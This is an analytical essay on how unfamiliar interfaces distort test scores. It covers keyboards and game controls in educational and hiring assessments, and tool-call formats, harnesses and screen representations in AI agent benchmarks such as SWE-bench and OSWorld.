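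Younger pupils are an obvious concern. In 2012 the national assessment tried out online writing with fourth-graders, sampling roughly 10,400 pupils from 510 schools, according to the Fordham Institute. *How did young students perform with a computer-based writing assessment?* (eSchool News, 2014) quotes the official conclusion that the children could "organize and convey their thoughts well enough" for markers to apply the usual scoring guide. This shows that such a test is possible, but a child whose essay is good enough to mark could still have written a better one by hand.

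Surveys also leave it unclear who still loses marks. According to SETDA's *NAEP* (2014), a post by an American association for education technology, pupils with more access to technology and more practice in using it for schoolwork scored significantly higher on the 2011 national writing test. Those pupils may have benefited from knowing the keyboard, but they may also have had better-equipped schools and more help at home. Studies that measured typing directly provide stronger evidence, which suggests that slow typists can lose marks even when the average pupil loses none.

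The most recent of these studies, a 2024 report by Wools and colleagues, uses data from 2019. They looked for questions that were unexpectedly hard in some of 27 countries, which might happen if pupils there had less experience with on-screen tools. They conclude that the technology-enhanced questions showed no such pattern. But two interactive-problem questions behaved differently in more than ten countries, and the researchers classify one of them as technology-enhanced, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Still, the interactive problems as a whole varied no more between countries than the ordinary questions did. This is fair evidence against a large national disadvantage from the new formats, but it reveals little about individual pupils who are slow with a mouse or keyboard.

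## Game experience and game mechanics in assessment scores

Schools teach nearly every pupil to use a keyboard, but most people who are good with game controls learned them in their spare time. A game-based test may therefore favour people who play games. Physics Playground, in which players draw simple machines to move a ball to a balloon, is well suited to studying this effect because researchers have described its controls in detail and experimented with its rules.

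### Drawing a machine that works

*How Task Features Impact Evidence From Assessments Embedded in Simulations and Games* (Almond, Kim and colleagues, 2014) describes the game's four machines. They include ramps, which are lines for the ball to roll along, and pendulums, which swing from a pin and knock the ball. They also include levers, which turn without a fixed pivot, such as a plank balanced on the tip of a shark's fin in one level.

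A springboard takes more steps. In a level named Spider's Web, the balloon hangs above the ball. The player draws a board, pins it to a ledge in two places and attaches a heavy weight to pull it down. When she deletes the weight, the board flings the ball upwards. She may also need to draw a ramp near the top of the screen to keep the ball from flying over the balloon.

The player needs some knowledge of physics to see that the board will store energy and then lift the ball. Placing the pins and drawing a heavy enough weight take both knowledge of physics and skill with the mouse. Small differences in a pendulum's length, weight or timing can also leave the ball in a new place and give the player a new problem to solve, so two players who start with the same idea may soon be doing different tasks.

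The rules let players recover from slips with the mouse. Players can delete and redraw objects, get a new ball if the first one falls off the screen, and restart a level as often as they like. But each slip still takes time, which matters when a session has a fixed length.

A level's difficulty clearly depends on its layout as well as the machine it calls for, so a complicated machine doesn't necessarily make a level hard. Kim and Shute (2015), in *The interplay of game elements with psychometric qualities, learning, and enjoyment*, list solution rates for 28 levels that university students played. The rate was 100 per cent for the first springboard level and 19 per cent for the last.

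### How a level's features change the evidence

Some features of a level don't affect what it tests. Almond and colleagues expect a mirror image of the level Spider's Web to provide the same evidence as the original. Turning the level upside down, however, puts the ball above the balloon, so players can solve it with a simple ramp. Even decoration can matter, because players can pin a pendulum to the spider's web that the artist drew in the corner to give the level a theme.

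Almond and colleagues compare two levels that test whether a player understands how a pendulum works. In Golfing, the name suggests swinging a club, and a cloud above the ball hints at where to put the pin. Smiley has no such clues, and the best place for the pin is on the side of a large circle. A player who understands pendulums may still not think of using one in Smiley.

They measure the difference with the weight of evidence:

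W = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

H is the claim that the player understands pendulums, and E is what she does in the level. E supports H more strongly the more common it is among players who understand pendulums compared with players who don't.

Suppose that in Golfing, 80 per cent of players who understand pendulums draw one that works, and 20 per cent of the others do. In Smiley, the figures are 30 and 15 per cent. A tester who starts with a 50 per cent probability that a player understands pendulums should raise it to 80 per cent after a success in Golfing, but only to 67 per cent after a success in Smiley. The levels differ even more after a failure, which should lower the probability to 20 per cent in Golfing but only to 45 per cent in Smiley. The tester therefore learns almost nothing from a failure in Smiley.

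Smiley's extra difficulty can weaken a claim about a player's understanding of physics but strengthen one about their persistence, which the game's designers also wanted to measure. Almond and colleagues argue that Smiley measures persistence better than Golfing does, because most players finish Golfing too quickly to need any.

These predictions come from the levels' design, and Almond and colleagues say that designers need to test them on players. Smiley's solution rate among Kim and Shute's students was 93 per cent, higher than one would expect if its solution were well hidden. Those students were older than the pupils the game was first built for, and some may have solved the level without a pendulum.

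### Changing only the order of play

Kim and Shute tested whether one rule of the game affects what its scores mean. They randomly assigned 102 American undergraduates to one of two versions with the same levels. In the linear version, players had to solve a minimum number of levels in one group before the next group opened. In the nonlinear version, every level was open from the start.

Everyone played for two and a half hours and took a multiple-choice test of physics understanding before and after. A solution that used few objects, usually fewer than three, earned a gold badge worth two points, and any other solution earned a silver badge worth one.

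The table gives correlations with the second physics test and with playing video games regularly, all adjusted for students' results on the first physics test.

| | Physics: linear | Physics: nonlinear | Regular gaming: linear | Regular gaming: nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Levels solved** | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| **Gold badges** | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| **Silver badges** | 0.29 | −0.11 | near 0 | near 0 |

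The number of levels solved was about equally good evidence of physics understanding in both versions. Students with more silver badges, however, tended to do better on the physics test if they had played the linear version and slightly worse if they had played the nonlinear one. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05), while the difference for gold badges could easily be chance.

Kim and Shute suggest that players of the two versions had different aims. In the linear version, a silver badge was enough to open the next level, so players may have cared less about elegant solutions. In the nonlinear version, they could pick levels where they expected to win gold. This explanation is plausible, but Kim and Shute inferred the players' aims from their badges rather than asking them.

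Most players of the nonlinear version followed the suggested order until the levels became hard, so they made little use of their extra freedom. Scores were highly consistent in both versions, with reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.92. A tester who checked only reliability would have had no reason to suspect that a silver badge might mean something different in each version.

### Do regular players score higher?

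Kim and Shute counted students as gamers if they played video games at least a few times a week, as about half did. In both versions, gamers won more gold badges than non-gamers with the same score on the first physics test. Squaring the correlations shows that gaming accounted for 13 per cent of the remaining variance in gold badges in the linear version and 27 per cent in the nonlinear one. But with about 50 students in each group, a difference this large could easily arise by chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the linear version was fairer.

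Kim and Shute conclude that silver badges gave gamers no unfair advantage. But a player who solves a level elegantly at the first attempt gets gold and no silver, so a very good player may have few silver badges. Gamers also solved more levels overall. The near-zero correlation for silver is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

Only four of the 102 students had spent more than two hours playing a similar drawing game, so knowing this mechanic can't explain most of the gamers' advantage. The gamers may have controlled the mouse more steadily or been keener to replay a level for a better badge. They may also have been better at judging how objects move.

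Hours of play are a crude measure of experience, because an hour of a simple puzzle game prepares someone for different things than an hour of a shooting game. In *Video Game Pursuit (VGPu) Scale Development*, Sanchez and Langer (2019) therefore wrote a 19-item questionnaire about how much people seek out games, feel confident playing them, enjoy them and become absorbed in them. They gave it to 146 students, mostly American and some German, who then played three browser games.

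Enthusiasm for games, as measured by the questionnaire, had a correlation of 0.49 with scores in Curveball, in which the player moves the mouse to return a ball in a virtual racquetball court. The correlation was 0.27 for a simulated operation on a broken arm and 0.19 for Highgrounds, in which players take turns to buy troops and attack a base. Enthusiasm for games therefore accounted for about 24 per cent of the variance in Curveball scores, 7 per cent in the simulated operation and 4 per cent in Highgrounds.

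One explanation is that experience helps most when a game demands fast reactions. But the surgery score was also less reliable, because it came from a single round, while Sanchez and Langer averaged each student's Curveball scores over ten minutes of repeated play. Luck affects a single-round score more, which weakens its correlation with other measures, including game experience. The surgery game and Highgrounds also began with tutorials, which may have helped newcomers catch up.

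None of these games was designed as a test, and the students took no separate test of the abilities the games required. So the study shows that keen players scored higher, but not that the scores exaggerated their ability.

### Age, gender and a game with two thumbs

In *Novel 3-D action video game mechanics reveal differentiable cognitive constructs*, Ono, Sakurai and colleagues (2022) tested a purpose-built game on a wider range of people. They recruited 158 adults aged 18 to 74 in and around Kyoto, who took online cognitive tests and then played the action game on a smartphone. Players move through three-dimensional stages, shoot at enemies and can hide from them in tall grass.

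Younger people and men scored higher. Among the 154 people with complete data, age and gender together accounted for about 63 per cent of the variance in performance. Men scored about 0.71 units higher than women of the same age, on a scale with a standard deviation of roughly one.

Ono and colleagues expected most of these differences to come from unfamiliarity with games. They measured familiarity mainly by how often a player used both thumbs at once, one to move the character and the other to turn the view. Players can finish the game without doing this, partly because tilting the phone also turns the view, but people who play similar games are used to it.

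When Ono and colleagues accounted for two-thumb play, the gap between men and women fell only from 0.71 to 0.61, and the effect of age hardly changed. They concluded that familiarity mattered but couldn't explain most of the differences, and that some of the rest reflected cognitive ability.

The first part of that conclusion is more convincing than the second. Two-thumb play is a rough measure of experience, and it didn't predict performance among the older players, so adjusting for it could do little to remove the effect of unfamiliarity in that group. Ono and colleagues also left the cognitive test results out of this analysis. The remaining gaps could reflect ability, experience that two-thumb play doesn't capture, or less ease with a smartphone.

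### Evidence that experience matters less

Some of the same data suggest a smaller role for experience. Ono and colleagues also asked how many hours people had recently spent on games and how much they liked action games. Both answers initially helped predict performance, but recent hours no longer made a significant difference once the researchers adjusted for age, and liking action games no longer did once they adjusted for gender as well. Much of the apparent benefit of gaming may therefore arise because younger people and men play more. Only 120 people provided enough data for this analysis, so it could have missed a small benefit.

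The result for Highgrounds supports the same conclusion. Gaming experience probably distorts scores less in a slow, turn-based test of planning than in a game like Curveball. Even if the whole correlation of 0.19 reflected an unfair advantage, a person one standard deviation keener on games than average would be expected to score only about a fifth of a standard deviation higher.

A game can favour regular players and still measure what it is supposed to. In the nonlinear version of Physics Playground, gold badges correlated with gaming at 0.52, but they also correlated with the second physics test at 0.42 after controlling for the first. Kim and Shute also describe an earlier trial with 167 middle-school pupils, in which gold badges were related to physics scores both before and after play.

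Different parts of a game may depend on experience to different degrees. Among Ono and colleagues' 100 younger players, those who used hiding places more tended to do better at abstract reasoning, with a correlation of 0.30. In the whole sample, use of hiding places was not significantly related to two-thumb play. The researchers compared five game measures with six cognitive ones, so a few of their correlations probably arose by chance, but the one between hiding places and abstract reasoning was among the stronger results.

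The researchers report that the relationships between game performance and cognitive abilities disappeared among older players, and they warn that one game may not measure the same abilities at every age. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than that result suggests. Overall performance correlated with abstract reasoning at 0.28 among younger players and 0.22 among older ones. The correlation among older players wasn't statistically significant, largely because there were only 54 of them, and the two correlations are close enough that the true value could be the same in both groups. The researchers also set the age cutoffs, 50 for men and 40 for women, after seeing where performance dropped.

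*Shadowspect* is a puzzle game that tests spatial reasoning, the ability to picture and rearrange shapes. Players see the outlines of a solid figure from several sides and must build it from cubes, cones and other blocks. They can move and rotate the blocks and turn the camera. In *Learning analytics application to examine validity and generalizability of game-based assessment* (2022), Kim, Knowles and colleagues had pupils in Massachusetts play it as homework for four weeks, then used records of their play to predict their results on a conventional spatial test.

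The predictions correlated with the real results at 0.54 for all 42 pupils, 0.58 for the girls and 0.34 for the boys. The difference between the girls' and boys' correlations wasn't significant, which Kim and colleagues present as cautious evidence that the game was about equally precise for both. They describe this evidence as quite weak, and a sample of 24 girls and 18 boys is too small to make it strong.

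Equal precision also wouldn't show that the game was fair, because a correlation stays the same if every girl loses the same number of points. The study also didn't compare experienced players with newcomers. It found that pupils who enjoyed the game more got higher competency scores than others with the same spatial ability. Each extra point of enjoyment on a five-point scale was associated with about six more percentage points on the competency score. Pupils may have tried harder because they enjoyed the game, or enjoyed it because they were doing well.

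### Familiarity, training or selection?

Regular players might score higher because they find the controls easier, in which case the game underrates everyone else. Gaming may instead have trained the ability that the test measures, or people who already had that ability may have taken up gaming because they were good at it. In both of these cases the higher scores are correct, but if gaming trained the ability, there is still a question about who has had the chance to practise.

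Sanchez and Langer's account of gaming is consistent with all of these. People who like games play more, which makes them better and more confident, so they play even more. After years of this, a correlation between experience and scores can't show which came first.

Whether regular players' higher scores are a distortion may depend on the test. Kim and Shute cite research that links gaming to better spatial abilities and attention. If gaming improves spatial reasoning, regular players deserve their higher scores in *Shadowspect*, because spatial reasoning is the skill that test measures. In *Physics Playground*, the same improvement could help someone place a pin correctly without understanding any more physics.

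Controlling for scores on Kim and Shute's physics pretest makes it less likely that gamers won more gold badges just because they already knew more physics. But the pretest was short, and its two forms had reliabilities of only 0.71 and 0.50, so controlling for it doesn't remove all the differences in prior knowledge.

Suppose gaming experience doesn't help with the controls, but regular players know more physics, with a correlation of 0.4 between gaming and knowledge. Suppose also that knowledge correlates with gold badges at 0.7. Adjusting for scores on a perfect physics test would then reduce the correlation between gaming and badges to zero. With a test whose reliability is 0.6, a correlation of about 0.14 would remain. That is well below the 0.36 and 0.52 that Kim and Shute found, so on these assumptions differences in physics knowledge can't explain the whole advantage. Gamers could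 still have had better spatial reasoning or more persistence, which the study didn't measure separately.

Women also won fewer gold badges than men in both versions, with correlations of −0.53 in the linear version and −0.38 in the nonlinear one. In Sanchez and Langer's sample, men scored much higher on the questionnaire about games. Kim and Shute analysed gaming and gender separately, so it isn't clear how much of the gamers' advantage is due to gender, or how much of the men's advantage is due to gaming. They suggest that men may have cared more about the scoreboard, which would be a difference in motivation rather than in physics or control.

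Employers have to weigh a gap between groups against how well the game predicts job performance. *Fair play?* (Melchers and Basch, 2022) examines how scores in a simulation game relate to job-related variables as well as sex and age. Suppose young men score ten points higher than other applicants. The game may be measuring something the job needs if they also do correspondingly better at work, but if they do no better, the employer is rejecting good applicants for lacking a skill the job doesn't require.

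A randomised practice experiment, like the one suggested for the doctors' simulated cases, could separate familiarity from selection more directly. People who rarely play games could practise with Physics Playground's drawing tools by tracing shapes and pinning them in marked places, with no physics problems to solve. If they then did no better in the game than newcomers who hadn't practised, selection would look more plausible, although too little practice could also explain the result.

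Sanchez and Langer cite evidence that a chance to practise narrows the gap between men and women in video games. This suggests that at least part of the gap comes from something people can learn, but it doesn't show whether practice teaches them to use the controls or improves the underlying ability.

### Teaching the controls first

Designers can try to reduce the advantage with a tutorial. Kim and Shute gave students an interactive lesson in the controls, a short video about the four machines and six warm-up levels, which together took up to ten minutes. The gamers still had an advantage afterwards. We can't tell whether the tutorial reduced it, because the study, like Horkay and colleagues' study of online writing, had no comparison group without a tutorial.

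Ono and colleagues admit that their tutorial was short and incomplete. It taught players how to deal with enemies in general, but some types appeared only in the main stages. Someone used to action games might quickly work out how to beat them, while a newcomer might not manage it within the ten stages. Older players in particular may still have been learning when the game ended, and Ono and colleagues suspect that some had hardly begun to learn.

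A tutorial that ends after a set time ends too soon for slow learners. A tester could instead let each player continue until she can use the controls. In Physics Playground, the player might have to put a pin exactly where an arrow points, hang a ready-made weight from it and delete an object on request. These exercises require almost no physics. The tester could also record how long each player needed and check whether those who took longest still did unexpectedly badly in the scored levels.

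### Leaving out the early attempts

Another remedy is to discard everyone's first few results. Suppose a newcomer and a regular player understand physics equally well, but the newcomer scores 20 points lower on the first level because of the controls. If the gap halves with every level, it is 10 points on the second, 5 on the third and 2.5 on the fourth. The average gap over all four levels is about 9 points. If the tester drops the first two levels, the average gap is less than 4 points.

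Dropping early levels from the score corrects for game experience only if the gap between regular players and newcomers closes in later levels. If a regular player stays 10 points ahead because he is better at physics, dropping levels rightly leaves his lead unchanged. A tester can check by plotting the gap level by level. A gap that shrinks quickly suggests that unfamiliar controls caused it. A steady gap is harder to interpret, because newcomers might need hours, not minutes, to catch up.

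People's scores on the early levels must also differ for leaving those levels out to change a ranking. In Kim and Shute's list, each of the first eleven levels had a solution rate of at least 95 per cent, so leaving them out would hardly change a ranking by number of levels solved, though it could change one by gold badges.

Shortening a test also makes it less reliable. If 28 comparable levels give a reliability of 0.90, leaving out eight lowers it to about 0.87. This small loss is worth accepting only if the early levels mostly reflect trouble with the controls.

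Dropping practice levels is also safer than dropping everyone's first try at each level. When a player first sees Smiley, her first drawing may be the best evidence of whether she thinks of a pendulum. By the third try, she may have found the answer from watching her earlier attempts fail.

### Simpler controls and different scoring

Simpler controls would be the most direct way to help newcomers, but they can make a game too easy for everyone else. Ono and colleagues made their game complex enough that skilled young players wouldn't all get top scores. As a result, the older players' scores were bunched near the bottom, which made their abilities hard to tell apart. A game simple enough for people who have never played before might instead bunch experienced players' scores near the top.

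Part of that conflict comes from making a game harder through its controls. A designer could keep the controls easy and make the physics harder, in line with Almond and colleagues' recommendation that a game get as much of its challenge as possible from the target skill. In Physics Playground, the software could snap a pin to the nearest sensible point, while the player still chose the machine and roughly where to put it. But if the software chose the exact pivot, it would make a decision that may depend on understanding pendulums.

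Changing what counts towards the score may be easier than changing the controls. Players earn a gold badge by using few objects. Someone who draws a sound lever and then adds two more lines to correct a shaky line gets silver, although she may understand levers just as well. A tester interested only in physics could give her full credit for the lever. Similarly, a tester using the Kyoto game to measure abstract reasoning might do better to score the use of hiding places than overall performance, which depends partly on two-thumb play.

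Such changes need testing as well. Kim and Shute altered only the order in which levels opened, and this may have changed what a silver badge meant. They recommend that designers watch people play early and often to learn what players are trying to do, and adjust the scoring rules accordingly.

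## Tool formats, action syntax and screen reading in AI agents

A newcomer to Physics Playground can practise with the mouse until she can put a pin where she wants it. An AI model starts a test with the command formats it learned in training, and during the test it can learn a new one only from its instructions and the harness's error messages. Researchers can measure how much an awkward format lowers a model's score by running the same model on the same tasks with a different format.

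### One step of an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting to three o'clock on Thursday. The harness gives the model the request, the calendar and the available tools. Developers usually define a tool by its name, a description and the type of each input, as *Notation Matters* (2026) explains. They write this in JSON, a text format that puts data into labelled fields between braces. The model decides which meeting to move and writes a call to the calendar tool with the meeting's number and new time. The harness parses the call (turns the text into a command), and the calendar program carries it out. The harness then sends the result back to the model.

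Even if the model decides correctly, the step can fail at any other stage. Sometimes the model hasn't been given all the information it needs. Early versions of the software written to present tool definitions more compactly to the K2-Horizon language models left out or distorted some details. Fixing this raised accuracy in one test of tool calls from 74.65 to 76.98 per cent (*K2-Horizon*, 2026).

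The model may also write "Thursday 3pm" where the tool requires a date and time in a fixed form, or forget a closing brace, so the harness can't parse the call. A well-formed call can still fail if the calendar program responds too slowly and the harness stops waiting.

Many commands print nothing when they succeed, and a model may mistake the lack of output for failure and repeat the command. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness for repairing programs that avoids this problem by telling the model when a command ran successfully and produced no output.

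### How small errors add up

Suppose that 98 per cent of a model's actions are validly formed, that errors occur independently, and that a single invalid action ends the run. The chance of getting through 50 actions is then

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

A model that always chose the right action but formatted only 98 per cent of its actions validly would still fail almost two-thirds of such tasks. A model that formatted 99.5 per cent validly would complete 78 per cent of them. A difference of 1.5 percentage points in valid syntax therefore becomes a difference of about 41 points in the score, even if the two models make equally good decisions.

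Error messages and retries change this result. If v is the chance that an action is valid at first and r is the chance that the model eventually repairs an invalid one, the action goes through with probability

v + (1 − v) × r

Yang and colleagues' data on edits to program files give a realistic value for r. With their harness, GPT-4 Turbo eventually succeeded with 90.5 per cent of edits, but after one failed attempt the chance of eventual success fell to 57.2 per cent. These figures imply that about 78 per cent of edits worked first time. The table applies r = 57.2 per cent to the example.

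| After an invalid action | Chance that each action goes through | Chance that all 50 do |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 98% | 36% |
| The model repairs 57.2% of errors | 99.1% | 65% |
| The model gets one retry, which is valid 98% of the time | 99.96% | 98% |

The middle row is more realistic than the last because a model that has failed once is more likely than usual to fail again. The edit may be hard, or the model may copy its own mistake from the record of the run. Yang and colleagues tried to limit the mistakes left in the record. Their harness rejects a malformed reply and lets the model try again until its reply is valid, then removes all but the first error message from the record.

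Retries also use up steps. If 80 per cent of a model's actions are valid and it can retry each failed action as often as needed, a task that requires 50 valid actions takes 62.5 attempts on average, so a limit of 60 steps would end most runs early. A retry helps only when the harness detects the error. If the model enters the wrong meeting's number, the call is still valid and the calendar program moves the wrong meeting.

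The assumption of independent errors matters as well, because the average rate of valid actions isn't enough to predict the score. If 98 per cent of actions are valid, a 50-action run contains one invalid action on average. If errors end the run, no run would succeed if each contained exactly one, but 98 per cent would succeed if all the invalid actions fell in the other 2 per cent.

### Commands for editing and searching

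To find out which part of an interface affects scores, researchers have to change one part at a time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the harness, the test environments and the token limits (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Because all three changed together, researchers can't attribute the improvement to any one of them.

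Yang and colleagues changed one part of their harness at a time and tested each version on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports in which the agent has to change a program's code so that its tests pass. The harness added special commands to the shell, the text interface where programmers type commands. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo succeeded with the full harness and with each variation.

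| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| **Full SWE-agent** | 18.0% |
| **Editing:** special command without a syntax check | 15.0% |
| **Editing:** no special command | 10.3% |
| **Searching:** no special commands | 15.7% |
| **Searching:** results one at a time | 12.0% |
| **Viewing files:** 30 lines at a time instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| **Viewing files:** whole file at once | 12.7% |
| **History:** every earlier result in full | 15.0% |
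| **Instructions:** no worked demonstration | 16.3% |

The editing command made the most difference. Without it, the model had to either rewrite a whole file to change a few lines or use a search-and-replace tool that is clumsy for multi-line changes. Neither method showed the model what it had changed. The editing command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result, and a syntax check discarded edits that would have introduced serious errors.

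The model did worse with one search interface than with none. The interface showed matches one at a time, much as a text editor does for a person. A person would probably have skimmed the matches and stopped, but the model tended to go through every one, which could use up its budget before it repaired anything.

The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. A gap of 3 points is nine tasks out of 300, and if the runs were independent, its standard error would also be about 3 points. The 7.7-point drop without the editing command is much better evidence of a real effect.

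Yang and colleagues' best-known figure, that their agent solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks than one using only the shell, also needs a correction because only their agent had seen a worked demonstration. When the shell agent was given one too, it solved 11 per cent of tasks, which narrows the gap to 7 points.

Most of the remaining failures had other causes. Yang and colleagues had another language model classify the 248 failed attempts, and it attributed 52 per cent to repairs that were wrong or too narrow and 23.4 per cent to a series of failed edits. Those failed edits account for about 58 tasks, or 19 per cent of the 300. Perfect editing could have added at most that many successes, and surely fewer, because the agent would have got some of those repairs wrong anyway.

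The strongest models no longer need these commands. The SWE-bench team now compares models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop of about 100 lines of code that gives them only a shell. In July 2025 the team announced a score of 65 per cent with this harness on 500 human-checked tasks. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0 per cent in the same harness on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, and nine other models had scored 92 per cent or more.

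These tasks differ from those in the 2024 experiment, and the bug reports have been public for years, so the rise overstates the growth in repair skill. But a model could hardly solve 97 per cent of the tasks if it had trouble editing files through a shell. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated.

### A reply rule that small models could not follow

Even a minimal harness has a reply format, although Vals AI says its minimal harness puts the burden "squarely on the model rather than the harness". Mini-SWE-agent requires every reply to contain a block of shell commands and ends the run if the model keeps breaking this rule.

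Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested small models that fit on an ordinary graphics card. Each model had to complete 18 tasks that involved producing files, such as a report or a cleaned dataset. The table shows how many runs broke mini-SWE-agent's reply rule and the average scores (from 0 to 1) in that harness and in pi, a small harness that uses structured tool calls.

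| Model size (parameters) | Runs with the format error | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Score in pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.75 billion** | 15 of 18 | 0.012 | 0.172 |
| **1.9 billion** | 15 of 18 | 0.029 | 0.409 |
| **3.7 billion** | 0 of 18 | 0.279 | 0.714 |
| **4.7 billion** | 16 of 18 | 0.150 | 0.893 |

A tester who used only mini-SWE-agent would conclude that the largest of these models could hardly do the tasks, and would rank it below the 3.7-billion-parameter model. In pi, the largest model completes most of the tasks and ranks first. The 3.7-billion-parameter model belongs to a different family from the others, so its training probably explains why it could follow the rule when a larger model couldn't.

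The reply rule can't explain the whole gap, because the two harnesses also differ in their prompts and tools. The 3.7-billion-parameter model never broke the rule and still scored much lower than it did in pi.

Pi created its own problems for the smallest model. In one task, the model tried to list a folder's contents but left out the quotation marks that the shell needed around the folder's name, so the shell returned an error saying there were too many arguments. The model issued 274 such commands, 273 of them identical, until the error messages had filled its context window. In the earlier formula, r was zero, so unlimited retries did not help.

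Wang and Huang built their own harness, Mingbird, which interrupts such loops. They ran the smallest model in it twice on each task, once with the rule that blocks repeated calls and once without. Switching the rule off lowered the average score by 0.411. Eight of the 18 tasks produced any of the required files only with the rule on, and none did so only with it off. The size of the loss is uncertain because repeating a run changed a task's score by 0.37 on average. Still, this test is better evidence about one component than a comparison between Mingbird and a rival harness, especially since Wang and Huang designed Mingbird, which won.

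### JSON, scripts and plain words

Larger models can also score much lower in an unfamiliar format. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, on 100 SWE-bench tasks in several formats. With everything in JSON, one Qwen model solved 4.33 per cent of tasks per attempt. It solved 27 per cent in XML, which labels the start and end of each item, and 33 per cent in a mixture of XML and Markdown, a simple way to format text.

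A second base model rose from 14.67 to 38 and then 42 per cent. It stayed ahead of the Qwen model throughout, so the format greatly changed the scores but not the order of the two models. The experiment changed both how the models received information and how they replied, so it can't separate the two effects.

K2-Horizon's developers tried to prevent such dependence on one format by training their models on nine combinations of formats for describing and calling tools. They wanted the models to learn what a tool does instead of one way of writing the call.

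Models trained as assistants also did better without JSON in *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025), which tested ten models as customer service and mental health agents. In one condition, the models called tools in the usual structured format. In the other, they listed every tool with YES or NO beside it, and simple software read the list. With the list, the share of replies that selected exactly the right tools rose from 69.1 to 87.5 per cent. GPT-5 rose from 85.9 to 92.2 per cent, while Kimi K2, an openly available model, gained more than 50 percentage points.

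Johnson and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the freer format, but the YES/NO prompt also had the model think first and then consider each tool in turn, which might have helped just as much in JSON. The tools also took no inputs, so the model never had to write a date or a customer number. The result is good evidence that the usual method underrated these models' ability to choose tools, but weak evidence that the JSON format was the cause.

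*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with short Python scripts. For example, a model asked for the circumference of one shape and the area of another could write two JSON calls or one script that called both functions. Fourteen models did the same 309 tasks each way. The table lists six of the models and the percentage of tasks each got right.

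| Model | JSON calls | Python script |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 81.9 | 62.1 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 72.2 | 82.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 73.5 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o scores almost 10 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in JSON but almost 28 points lower in Python. This reversal isn't visible in the average over all 14 models, which falls only from 78.6 in JSON to 77.0 in Python.

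The first three models in the table lost 20 to 27 points, mainly because they wrote `\n`, the code for a new line in many programming languages, where the script needed an actual line break. Any script longer than one line then failed. The prompt included a warning about this, but the harness allowed no second attempt. A harness that returned the error might have recovered many of the lost points, though the experiment didn't test that.

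Patel and colleagues conclude that newer generations of models have overcome the problem. That fits the GPT-5.6 models, but GPT-5.4-mini made the mistake and the older GPT-5-nano didn't. Training seems to matter more than release date. The functions in this test only returned the information the model had supplied, so the scores measure how well a model writes calls, not how well it uses the results.

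JSON also has limits when a task requires many separate look-ups at once. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the necessary JSON calls for up to 70 look-ups, but its accuracy fell to 75 per cent at 72 and to zero at 100. It managed all 100 with a script, which can repeat a call in a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 in JSON, so the limit depends on both the model and the format.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) also found that scripts outperformed ordinary calls under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. With scripts, success rose by 13.4 points for a Qwen model and 19.3 for a Nemotron model. A Gemma model gained 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

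The same step limit can be much tighter for JSON calls than for Python scripts, because a script can combine several actions in one step. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) classified failed attempts at tasks in simulated apps, where a JSON reply could contain only one call. Running out of steps caused 25.76 per cent of the JSON failures and 0.02 per cent of the Python failures. Faults in the simulation caused a larger share of failures in Python than in JSON, 28.3 per cent against 9.06. These are shares of failures, so they don't show which format completed more tasks.

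### Screenshots, marks and accessibility trees

An agent that operates desktop software has to find things on a screen. It may receive a screenshot and reply with the position of a click. Or it may receive an accessibility tree, which lists the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen as text. Operating systems provide this tree for blind users' screen-reading software. The tree can include each element's position, which the agent can then copy instead of estimating. A third method draws numbered boxes on the screenshot, and the agent replies with the number of a box.

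Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared these formats in *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop programs. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of two models completed.

| Observation format | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Screenshot** | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| **Screenshot and accessibility tree** | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| **Screenshot with numbered boxes** | 11.8 | 4.6 |

Adding the tree more than doubled both models' scores, which suggests that they often chose the right element to click but couldn't locate it on the screen. Numbered boxes helped GPT-4V about as much as the tree did but didn't help GPT-4o at all. A tester would therefore have rated the two models equal using plain screenshots, but put GPT-4V 7 points ahead using numbered boxes. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks, so most of the gap between people and models remained even with the best format.

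*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether a model can locate a named item on a screen, with no planning required. Its screenshots come from professional software with large screens and small icons. The target covers 0.07 per cent of the screenshot on average, equivalent to a square about 76 pixels wide on a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. The best model tested located 18.9 per cent of the targets. When a second model suggested where to look and the software cropped the picture accordingly, the figure rose to 48.1 per cent without further training. The gain came partly from the second model's knowledge of where programs usually put things and partly from the enlarged picture.

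Scores on this test rose quickly but still depended on which tools a model had. In November 2025 Google reported 72.7 per cent for its Gemini 3 Pro and 3.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A month later OpenAI reported 64.2 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 86.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, both with a Python tool, which a model can use to crop and enlarge a picture. The two companies may also have used different prompts and settings, so the tool may not explain all of the 60-point difference between GPT-5.1's two scores. But a reader who saw only Google's table would have concluded that GPT-5.1 could hardly locate small icons.

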